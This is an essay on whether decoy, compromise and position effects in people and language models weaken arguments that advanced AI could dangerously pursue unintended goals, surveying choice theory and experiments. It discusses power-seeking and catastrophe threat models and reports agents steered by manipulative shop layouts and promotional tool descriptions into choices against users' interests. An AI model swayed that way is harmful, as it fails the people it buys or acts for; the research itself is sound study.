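# Do human-like context effects in choice count against dangerous goal-directed optimization?

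## The argument from inconsistent choices and the human counterexample

A *context effect* is a change in the choice between two options that comes from something other than the options themselves, such as the other options on offer, the order of the list, the labels, or the description of the setting. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects in people for decades, and researchers now find them in language models too, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks for users. The finding bears on a dispute about AI risk. In a familiar argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI, a system skillfully and relentlessly pursues an unintended goal. Some people think that a system whose choices change with irrelevant details cannot be of that kind. Others answer that people's choices change in much the same way, yet people still pursue goals, sometimes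 to terrible effect.

### A decoy and what it breaks

Suppose that 100 shoppers choose between two laptops. A is light and has a small screen, B is heavy and has a large one, and 50 shoppers choose each. The shop then adds a third laptop, D, which is slightly heavier than A and has a slightly smaller screen. D is worse than A in every respect, but it is still lighter than B. Now 65 shoppers choose A, 30 choose B and 5 choose D. This 15-point rise in A's share is an example of the *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, in which adding an option that is worse than A in every respect, but not worse than B in every respect, raises the share choosing A. The numbers are invented, and the laptop example is adapted from *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of how people depart from the consistency principles of choice theory.

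The example breaks several conditions from choice theory, including one that concerns single choices. The economist Amartya Sen's *contraction condition*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry lists as property α, requires that a chooser who picks an option from a large menu also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Removing other options should not change the choice. If the same hundred shoppers faced both menus, 65 picked A from the three laptops and only 50 picked it from the two, so at least fifteen broke Sen's condition by picking A with D present and B with D absent.

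Shares and probabilities need conditions of their own. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option *i* has a fixed positive strength *v*ᵢ, and that the probability of choosing it from a menu *S* is its part of the total strength on offer:

P(*i* | *S*) = *v*ᵢ / Σ *v*ⱼ, summing over every option *j* in *S*.

When the probability of one option is divided by that of another, the sum cancels, leaving *v*ᵢ/*v*ₖ. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Among the shoppers, the odds of A against B rose from 1 to 65/30, or about 2.17. Researchers often report such a shift as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is about 0.77 nats. If IIA had held, A and B would still have split whatever D left over equally, with 47.5 each.

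*Regularity*, a weaker condition, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Luce's rule implies regularity, because a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and so lowers every existing share. A's rise from 50 to 65 violates regularity and therefore Luce's rule.

IIA is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns gambles. Under that axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them.

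### Two buses

A violation of IIA does not prove that nobody is maximizing anything, as a stock example from transport research shows. Half of a town's commuters like driving best. A quarter rank the red bus first, the blue bus second and the car last, and the remaining quarter rank the blue bus first, then the red bus, then the car. The shares are 50% car, 25% red bus and 25% blue bus. When the blue bus goes out of service, its passengers take the red one, and the shares become 50% car and 50% red bus. The odds of the car against the red bus fall from 2 to 1 to even, which violates IIA. But every commuter took their highest-ranked available option on both days, and their rankings stayed the same.

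Luce's rule goes wrong here. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) shows that, from the first day's shares, the rule predicts that two thirds of commuters will drive and one third will take the red bus once the blue bus is gone. This would mean that some of the blue bus's passengers switch to driving. The buses illustrate the *similarity effect*, in which an added option takes share mainly from the option it resembles. Gerard Debreu had made the point in 1960 with a record buyer who is more likely to pick Beethoven's Eighth than a Debussy quartet, until a second recording of the Eighth is added and takes share from the first.

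The same reasoning covers one commuter whose tastes vary from day to day. A *random utility model* describes a chooser whose values on each occasion come from a probability distribution, and who then takes the option that ranks highest. Tastes are *menu-independent* if that distribution stays the same whatever is on offer. A model with menu-independent tastes can violate IIA, as the commuters do, but it cannot violate regularity. Any ranking that puts A above both B and D also puts A above B. The rankings that lead to A from the menu of three are therefore a subset of those that lead to A from the menu of two, so they cannot be more probable. This is Sen's condition applied to one ranking at a time. It follows that no mixture of fixed tastes can raise A from 50 to 65 when D is added. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that the result extends to the mixed logit model, a flexible random utility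 model that can approximate nearly all the others.

The qualification about menu-independence matters. Regenwetter's *Random utility without regularity* builds random utility models in which tastes depend on the context, and these may violate regularity. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), the chooser has a stable preference but notices only some of the options, and adding an option can change which ones. Noise in the decision itself can also cause violations. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two choosers who each have a fixed preference order but sometimes pick a lesser option. Adding an option *z* raises the probability of choosing *x* from 0.2 to 0.3 for one and from 0.7 to 0.8 for the other. A violation of regularity therefore rules out a large and well-studied class of maximizers, but not all choosers with perfectly stable values.

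Another context effect is the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains share when an added option makes it the middle one. For example, a mid-priced camera sells better once the shop also stocks a more expensive, better model. This breaks IIA but doesn't necessarily break regularity. In *position effects* and *label effects*, the choice depends on where an option appears in the list, or on the letter or name attached to it. IIA and regularity don't apply here because the menu stays the same, but a chooser with a fixed, strict ranking of the options would still pick the same one each time.

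### The argument in steps

With these conditions in hand, the argument against catastrophe runs as follows.

1. A utility maximizer, meaning a system that always chooses the option ranked highest by one fixed scale of value, given its beliefs, makes choices that ignore irrelevant options.
2. The choices of language models do not ignore irrelevant options.
3. So language models are not utility maximizers.
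4. The argument for catastrophe needs utility maximizers.
5. So context effects in language models count against the argument for catastrophe.

Step 1 is Sen's condition again, and it holds only on a careful reading of "irrelevant". A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there is also an orange. These choices break Sen's condition but are reasonable, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Menus can also carry information. In *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, the author would take a £10 bet that 1+1=2 over a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1019489 ends in the digit 1, which has a chance of roughly one in four. Adding a third bet, £20 that 1019489 = 71 × 83 × 173, makes the £30 bet the best of the three, since 71 ends in 1. Commenters replied that anyone who had seen the third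 bet would prefer the £30 one even if the third were withdrawn, so IIA holds once the information is fixed. The author answered that every physical way of offering a menu leaks information. Step 1 still holds, at least, for added options that provide no new information and do not change what choosing the others amounts to.

If "scale of value" were read more loosely, step 3 would rule nothing out. Grace (2021) recounts the observation that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximizes the function that assigns 1 to whatever it does. Likewise, a scale that ranks "A with D on the menu" separately from "A without D" can accommodate any decoy effect. Step 3 rules something out only if the scale ranks the laptops themselves, rather than each laptop together with the other options available.

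The support for step 2 is experimental. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, both measured shifts in choice between two unchanged options after adding a third. These shifts are compatible with how a language model produces its answer. It assigns a score *u*ᵢ to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks token *i* with probability proportional to exp(*u*ᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly a random utility model, and it has the form of Luce's rule. But the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the menu, so adding D may change the scores of A and B. The formula therefore guarantees IIA among the tokens only for a fixed prompt,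 not across menus.

Some writers accept the argument only up to step 3. Nottingham spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models and, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, doubts that such functions are a helpful description, largely because the models' apparent preferences flip with wording, earlier context and random seed. Nottingham does not find this reassuring about safety and still wants near-guarantees of what a model will do.

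Step 4 comes from the older literature on AI risk, which includes the thought experiment of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a coherence argument, which holds that advanced AI will behave as if maximizing expected utility. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks the fear of misaligned superintelligence assumes that such a system would be "supercoherent", whereas people, apparently the most intelligent creatures, are "a hot mess". AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay that Peter Salib co-wrote, treats the absence of maximization in language models as a weakness in the classic argument. Its reason is that these models learned by imitating human text, not that they show decoy effects.

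A broader form of the argument does not involve menus. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts, and finds that longer reasoning makes the varying part more prominent. It concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal, and that this should affect which risk scenarios people find plausible. A critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that calling this variation "incoherence" departs greatly from the word's ordinary meaning. The objection also matters for menu effects, because a decoy can shift choices in the same way every time, and would then add nothing to the variation between attempts at the same question.

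### The human counterexample

At least fifteen of the hundred shoppers fail the test in steps 1 to 3, so they are not utility maximizers. Yet they earned the money for a laptop, found the shop and will presumably take the laptop home, and nobody would infer from the decoy's effect on their choices that they lack goals.

The human counterexample does not affect steps 1 to 3, but it challenges step 4, the claim that the argument for catastrophe needs utility maximizers, and therefore the conclusion. If people are not maximizers, and people have nevertheless planned wars and driven other species to extinction, then large deliberate harm does not require a maximizer. It may require only a *goal-directed* system, one that reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome across varied circumstances, even if its choices are not all consistent. The argument from inconsistent choices works only if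 "maximizer" has a single meaning that makes both step 1 and step 4 true. Reading it as "goal-directed system" throughout makes step 4 much easier to accept but makes step 1 false, because the shoppers are goal-directed and irrelevant options still affect their choices.

Several statements of the risk argument already do not depend on AI systems being maximizers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests its case on systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, but it explicitly does not assume that "maximizing expected utility" is a helpful description of such a system, or that the system plans in all circumstances. Grace notes that one can reach the worrying conclusion from the premise that highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous, since systems that pursue goals very competently will tend to get their way when their goals conflict with ours.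 Even the AI Frontiers essay, which sets the paperclip machine aside, warns that human-like AI could be catastrophic in the way humans are, by competing for scarce resources.

Defenders of step 4 can reply that, on the classic picture, AI catastrophe comes from a system that pursues one goal to the extreme, at the expense of everything else, and people rarely do that. Human inconsistency might be part of what makes human ambition survivable. On this view, *dangerous optimization*, which means pursuing an unintended goal persistently and capably enough to cause large harm, requires more consistency than ordinary goal pursuit, so the example of the shoppers proves little about it.

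The human counterexample also has a weak and a strong form, which people tend to confuse. The weak form is that context effects do not prove that goal pursuit is absent. Humans are enough to establish this, because they show context effects and also pursue goals. But a language model could still show the effects and have no real goals. Context effects could also still be some evidence against danger. If systems without a stable goal show decoy effects more often than systems with one, then finding these effects in a model should somewhat lower one's estimate of the danger, even though the human case means they are not proof.

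The strong form is that a system that shows these effects pursues its goals about as well as it would without them. The violations would then be *surface violations*, inconsistencies that change choices between near-equal options but not which goals the system pursues. Rieskamp and colleagues allow something close to this for people when they write that violations may be adaptive where time, knowledge or resources are scarce. A commenter in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* grants that humans sabotage themselves but argues that "they still control the earth" and that the fate of gorillas depends on them.

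That remark is about humanity as a whole, whereas a decoy experiment tests individuals. Firms, armies and governments control the earth, and they have ways of catching their members' mistakes, so their control doesn't show how the fifteen shoppers fared. The shoppers may have lost nothing by switching to A if the two laptops were about equally good for them, or they may have ended up worse off because they needed the large screen.

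## Context effects measured in language models

Researchers have looked for context effects in language models in two ways. Some add an option to a menu, which tests IIA and, if they record how often the model chooses each option, regularity. Others keep the options fixed and change only their order, labels or description. This second method can show that a model is sensitive to presentation, but not that it violates IIA or regularity.

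### Adding a candidate, a film or a portfolio

In an early decoy experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) replaced the laptops with job candidates. For *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now several generations old, to act as a fair recruiter and hire one person for a job with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing post, the target (the candidate whom the decoy should help) had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, which is worse than the target on both counts but better than the competitor on patient care. They tested six occupations, with and without the decoy, and put the candidates in every possible order. They read the choice probabilities directly from GPT-3.5 and sampled 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

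The decoy raised the target's probability in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy held the same degree as the target. These results violate regularity, and therefore IIA, because the target's own probability rose, not just its share relative to the competitor. Position bias alone cannot explain them. Averaged over all orders, a model that chose purely by position would pick the target half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three, so adding the decoy would lower the target's probability.

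Valkanova and Yordanov then varied the third candidate's qualifications across the whole grid. A candidate worse than the target alone tended to help the target, one worse than the competitor alone tended to help the competitor, and one worse than both made little difference, which matches the human pattern. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. The target gained when the third candidate had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, which left the target in the middle. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped only a target of the same gender. A long warning that explained the decoy effect and advised comparing candidates in pairs did not reduce the effect on average.

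A moderate average shift can come from near-complete reversals in a few orderings rather than a slight shift in each. In one ordering of the nurses, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy.

Other tasks soon gave similar results. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options changed how models ranked the rest, which breaks IIA. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for four effects: attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion, in which a decoy close to A pushes choices toward B. All four appeared, although the decoy positions that helped or hurt an option differed somewhat from those found in people. Context also affected the models' suggestions and lists of pros and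 cons. Xie and colleagues describe the match with people as qualitative. A qualitative match is enough to count against IIA, but an attraction effect breaks regularity only if the target's own share rises, not just its share relative to the competitor.

Upadhyay tested Sen's conditions directly in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*. Four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) recommended films from MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings. Depending on the model, they violated IIA in 30–59% of cases and Sen's contraction condition in 37–65%. Preference cycles, in which a model favors film X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, were much rarer, at 5–13%. Sen's expansion condition requires that if two films tie for best on one list, either both or neither are best on any longer list that includes it. The models violated this condition in 4–6% of cases.

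Random choice provides a baseline for these figures. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, and picking at random from every menu would violate the contraction condition half the time when a menu of three shrinks to two. The models' choices between pairs of films were clearly more consistent than that, but their choices from larger menus may not have been. Where several films are nearly as good as each other, a little randomness could produce many of the failures even if the added films had no influence. The experiment therefore shows violations of IIA and contraction in single recommendations. Testing regularity would require repeated choices from each menu, because regularity concerns probabilities.

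Buchanan and Foster come closer to separating randomness from a menu effect, because for open models they read the scores behind the choice. They tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and then saw a third that was worse than both. They score adherence to IIA as 2/(1 + e^|*D*|), where *D* is the change in the log-odds between the original two, so 1 means no change. Average scores ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a shift of about 2.7 nats) to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B (about 0.16 nats), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50 (about 1.1 nats). The models did far better on the other tests. Once the effect of position was averaged out, every model favored the portfolio with higher return and lower risk whenever a pair included one, and 86–100% of the triples that could have contained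 a cycle did not.

Large changes in log-odds need not change many choices, so these shifts can be consistent with the hiring experiment, where a candidate worse than both others had little influence. A fall from 5 nats to 3 lowers the probability of choosing the favorite from 99.3% to 95.3%, whereas an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not, so the instability becomes visible only near indifference. Their result violates IIA but doesn't establish a violation of regularity. Added options also don't always act as decoys. In Jev, a commercial decision model, Rajput and colleagues found that every added option moved the odds, but in the direction of a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect.

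The clear case of a regularity violation in these experiments comes from two 2023 models. The evidence on IIA is broader and includes models from 2026.

### Moving a product on the page

Shopping agents offer a more practical test because they must weigh prices and ratings while dealing with page layout. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose something suitable for a typical person. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

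All three agents favored the top row. Other things equal, being placed there added 1.22 nats to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The agents differed on columns, with GPT-4.1 favoring the leftmost, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preferred row from the bottom to the top.

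The agents still chose cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products more often, as expected. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, raising its rating by a tenth of a star increased that chance to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model. But position also had a strong effect on some models. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, though only a 17% increase for Gemini.

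Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one right answer. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Larger differences reduced these errors. Telling the agents to ignore position or replacing the page with a plain text list did little to remove the effect of position. Because every page held eight products, the experiment shows only sensitivity to presentation, and the formula behind its estimates assumes IIA.

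Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran a larger experiment with 17 models and over 80,000 trials. An agent looked at two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. In some trials the products differed in price and rating, and in others the researchers made the prices and ratings equal. Thirty people also chose between the pairs with unequal prices and ratings. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in a product's chance of being chosen.

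| Chooser | Seen first | Seen first, price and rating equal | Higher rating | Lower price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +46.7 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | +48.8 | +33.8 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +61.8 | +24.5 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −4.1 | +77.6 | +15.2 |
| People | +4.0 | not tested | +5.0 | +9.4 |

Product order hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices when the products differed, but mattered a great deal when they were otherwise identical, much as someone who believes in surface violations would predict. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of price and rating, so order replaced the comparison instead of just breaking ties. Of the 17 models, 15 favored the higher-rated product and 13 the cheaper one by a statistically significant margin, so most were more like Gemini than Nano in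 this respect.

Here again the menu did not change, so the order effects show sensitivity to presentation. So do the effects of the short sales messages that Cherep and colleagues added to some products, such as a claim to be a best seller. When price and rating were equal, these messages shifted choices by roughly 10–60 points in most models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that cues about whether a purchase is for pleasure or practical use can also shift choices. Responding to a sales message is not always a mistake, because the message may carry information about the product, unlike a randomly assigned tab position.

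An order effect can also be measured by the price premium it offsets. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two otherwise identical products and raised the price of one in steps. For models that respond strongly to price, being listed first offset a premium of at most 3.2%. The figure was 14% for GPT-4o mini and above 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The small premiums contrast sharply with the doubling that Allouah and colleagues estimated. This may be partly because price was the only difference between the two products and so was easy to notice, whereas everything varied at once on the eight-product pages.

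Buecheler and colleagues also point out that a bias toward the first option can be mistaken for indifference. Llama-3.1-8B took the first option in about 97% of trials. If an experimenter lists each product first half the time and pools the results, such a model appears indifferent between the products, even though it has barely compared them.

The most worrying results come from shops designed to steer the buyer. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks. Each task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. They compared a neutral version of each marketplace with one that had the same catalog and true prices but used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, biased ranking and charges that appear late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs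 and 17.3% of steered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main comparison, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at its low reasoning setting.

Not all of this drop is a context effect in the narrow sense, because a late charge or a buried listing changes what the agent knows when it chooses. Some tests isolate a single technique. On the general retail site, sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 100% to 63.3%. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. The move raised the number of runs in which agents opened the product's page from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number in which they bought it from none to 48.

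This evidence also concerns presentation, but tie-breaking cannot explain it, because a better product was available. Li and colleagues trace much of the problem to agents that stop searching after finding a few acceptable options. In 50 steered runs on a site with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high reasoning setting always bought a product from the first page that met the user's firm requirements, but it never bought the best one.

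When a user asked for a light laptop with a long battery life, giving neither priority, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat the quality named first as more important. Over a set of such requests, it bought the product that was best on that quality, among those it had looked at, in 45 of 50 runs with the qualities in one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed.

### Describing a tool

Agents also choose between tools, which are software functions they can call to look something up or carry out an action. They usually know a tool only by its name, description and inputs. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. When they added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and should be used whenever possible, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than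 seven times as often as the other. A combination of edits raised the ratio above eleven.

The order of the tools also mattered. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every edited description in both positions.

The added sentences changed which tool the model chose but hardly affected whether it got the job done. GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly in 81.0% of cases with identical descriptions and in 78.9% with the most effective added sentence. But such a small difference is almost guaranteed when the tools themselves are identical. If the better-advertised tool had been worse, the same susceptibility could have made the model fail more often.

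*Advertising to Agents* (2026) repeats the test with newer models. They chose the tool with the promotional description more often than chance, by 46 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, 32 for GPT-5.4-mini and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's figure is low partly because it picked the second-listed tool in 74% of trials, regardless of the description. In two areas where Claude had no strong position preference, the promotional description's advantage was 39 points. Like the 2025 tool results, these are evidence about presentation, not about IIA or regularity.

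### Telling position from letter

When options are labeled A to D in order, the first option is always A. A model that picks it too often may prefer the first position, the letter A, or both. Shuffling the options does not separate these preferences if the first position is always labeled A. To separate them, researchers have to vary the letters independently of position or replace the letters.

The older literature attributed the bias mostly to the letters labeling the options. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a 2024 conference paper that found letters to matter more than positions, as well as a preference for "A" across 43 models. More recent tests suggest otherwise. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the answer options from 400 legal questions, without the questions, and put the correct answer in each of the four positions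 in turn. The bias depended more on position than on the letter. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels and saw no meaningful difference. In checks on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict, and an advantage of only 2.1 percentage points for the verdict listed first. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points in some question formats.

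Position effects in recent models are often modest, though they can vary with the task even within one model. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first-listed person between 45% and 58% of the time when judging which of two people was more persuasive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled policy options in simulated international crises. A GPT model chose the second of two options 61.8% of the time in arms control scenarios but 49.9% of the time in scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, while Gemini chose the two options almost equally often in both.

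Models may answer less consistently when they have more options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) measured how often a model's answer to a legal exam question changed between presentations of the same options. With 32 options, the answer changed for 65% of questions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 87% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 98% with GLM-5.3-Flash. All eight models in the comparison were more consistent and more accurate on questions with four options. But the longer menus belonged to different questions, and a model guessing among 32 answers will rarely guess the same one twice. All five of these 2026 tests of option order and lettering measure sensitivity to presentation.

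### Which effects have a human counterpart

The human counterexample applies only to context effects that people also show. These include decoy, compromise and similarity effects, which psychologists first described in people. They also include order effects, since Cherep and colleagues note that people sometimes favor the first of two items and sometimes the last. Advertising copy influences people too. But the effects can differ in size between people and models. In the shopping experiment, changing the order shifted people's choices by 4 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's by 89.

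A preference for an option's letter has little or no human counterpart. A person who has decided on the second laptop uses "B" only to point to it. But a language model that must answer with a single letter can assign a higher score to "A" than to "B" independently of the options' content. Valkanova and Yordanov had to average over orderings because of both this preference and the effect of position. There is no group of successful people with a strong preference for the letter A to compare such a model with, so only experiments on models can show whether it can still pursue a goal effectively.

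## Context effects in people, and whether those people still reach their goals

The human counterexample works only if people show the context effects that researchers now find in models and still reach their goals. The attraction effect, the best known of these, is large in some experiments and missing from others, and few researchers have studied whether people who show it do worse than people who don't.

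### Beer, cars and lotteries in numbers

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, first demonstrated the decoy effect. They asked 153 business students to choose between options in six product categories: beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Each option was described by two numbers. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy meant to favor the cheaper beer (the target), such as a third beer that cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. Averaged over the six categories, adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 points, though students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option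 cannot increase the share of an existing one.

The size of the effect depended on whether the decoy was worse than the target on quality or on price. The $1.80 beer with the rating of 40 matches the target on price, where the target is strong, and is worse on quality, where the target is weak. Decoys of this kind added 13 points on average, and lowering the rating further, to 30, did not increase the effect. A decoy with the target's quality but a higher price added only 4 points.

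Those figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference than between the groups. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

The individual answers also show how noisy such choices are. Excluding the few cases where a student picked the decoy, 109 of 541 choices changed between the two sessions. In 69, the student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, as an attraction effect predicts. In the other 40, the student did the reverse. If unrelated changes of mind were equally likely in both directions, the decoy accounts for a net 29 choices, or about one in twenty of the 541.

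Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger shifts among 372 students. Given a choice between a $1.90 beer and a better one at $2.80, 31% chose the cheaper beer. Its share rose to 43% when the menu included a decoy, a third beer worse than the cheaper one, and fell to 19% when the decoy was worse than the $2.80 beer instead. For a car with a smooth ride but poor mileage, the corresponding shares were 39%, 62% and 23%. Simonson warned some of the students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. In this group, the gap between an option's shares with the two decoys was about 17 points wider.

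The same experiment tested the compromise effect with televisions, apartments, calculators, mouthwashes and calculator batteries. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. The effect also appeared when the added option was not for sale. Students chose one battery 66% of the time when they also read about an unavailable battery that made it the middle option, and 40% of the time when the unavailable battery put its rival in the middle.

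### Fruit, jelly beans and olive oil

By 2014, marketing courses commonly taught the attraction effect. The bestseller *Predictably Irrational* opens with it and describes a business school class in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84%. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) could not reproduce that result or several other often-cited ones.

They suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing the options with numbers. In a real shop, people look at a television's picture instead of reading that its quality is 7.3. So in 19 of their studies, people chose between things they could see, taste or recognize by name, such as an apple and an orange, with a moldy orange as the decoy. None of the 19 produced an attraction effect. In one, adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters significantly reduced the share of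 Volvic Spring Water, the option the decoy was meant to help, from 70% to 52%.

Frederick and colleagues also presented the same options in two ways. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a decoy with a 23% chance of $507 raised the share choosing the second gamble from 14% to 28% when the chances were given as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they were shown as the shaded part of a wheel. In a study of televisions, the decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number, and lowered it from 53% to 35% when picture quality was shown in a photograph. The fall did not recur in a survey of about 4,000 web users, but the difference between numbers and pictures did.

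Across all 38 studies, a significant attraction effect appeared in four of the five cases where the options were presented only as numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description. It appeared in none of the 27 cases where people could experience at least one attribute directly.

Yang and Lynn had even less success producing the attraction effect. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), they made 91 attempts across 23 kinds of product and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than they expected given the statistical power of their experiments. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) summarizes their results: the effect appeared in only 24% of the purely numerical choices and 4% of those that used words or pictures.

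The original researchers replied. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that other influences on choice are usually stronger and can hide the effect, and that people may not notice that the decoy is inferior. He was therefore not surprised that the effect is absent from many experiments, but said that it often appears in properly designed ones and in studies of real choices, especially where price is an attribute. Huber, Payne and Puto wrote in their own reply, which Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote, that a decoy has a weaker effect on someone who clearly prefers one of the two options. Crosetto and Gaudeul regard this as a limitation of the whole literature, because its studies had covered only people who were close to indifferent.

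If the replies are right, human context effects are mostly surface violations, as the strong form of the human counterexample requires. But people would then not be a precedent for a chooser that drops a clear preference when a decoy appears. And because experimenters have mostly used nearly equal options, the claim that decoys don't change clear preferences has been tested less than it should be, given its importance.

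Later experiments suggest that Frederick and colleagues were slightly wrong about when decoys work. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed about 1,500 people photographs of olive oil bottles and told them that bigger bottles cost more. The decoys were bottles with less oil in them. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised the share choosing the full big one from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a partly filled small bottle raised the share choosing the full small one from 57.5% to 80.1%. These shifts are as large as Simonson's, even though participants saw no numbers. But when the options differed in qualities such as color, which people cannot perceive as larger or smaller amounts, the effect reversed, and the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it was meant to promote. The attraction effect seems to depend on whether people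 can see how far the decoy falls short.

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their methods in advance and tested 2,293 people on six consumer goods. They found a robust attraction effect, whose strength varied with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or graphs. They also describe an earlier experiment on visual judgments in which three of the six possible orders gave a strong attraction effect and two gave a strong effect in the opposite direction, so the average effect was small. GPT-4's choices in the hiring experiment were similarly uneven.

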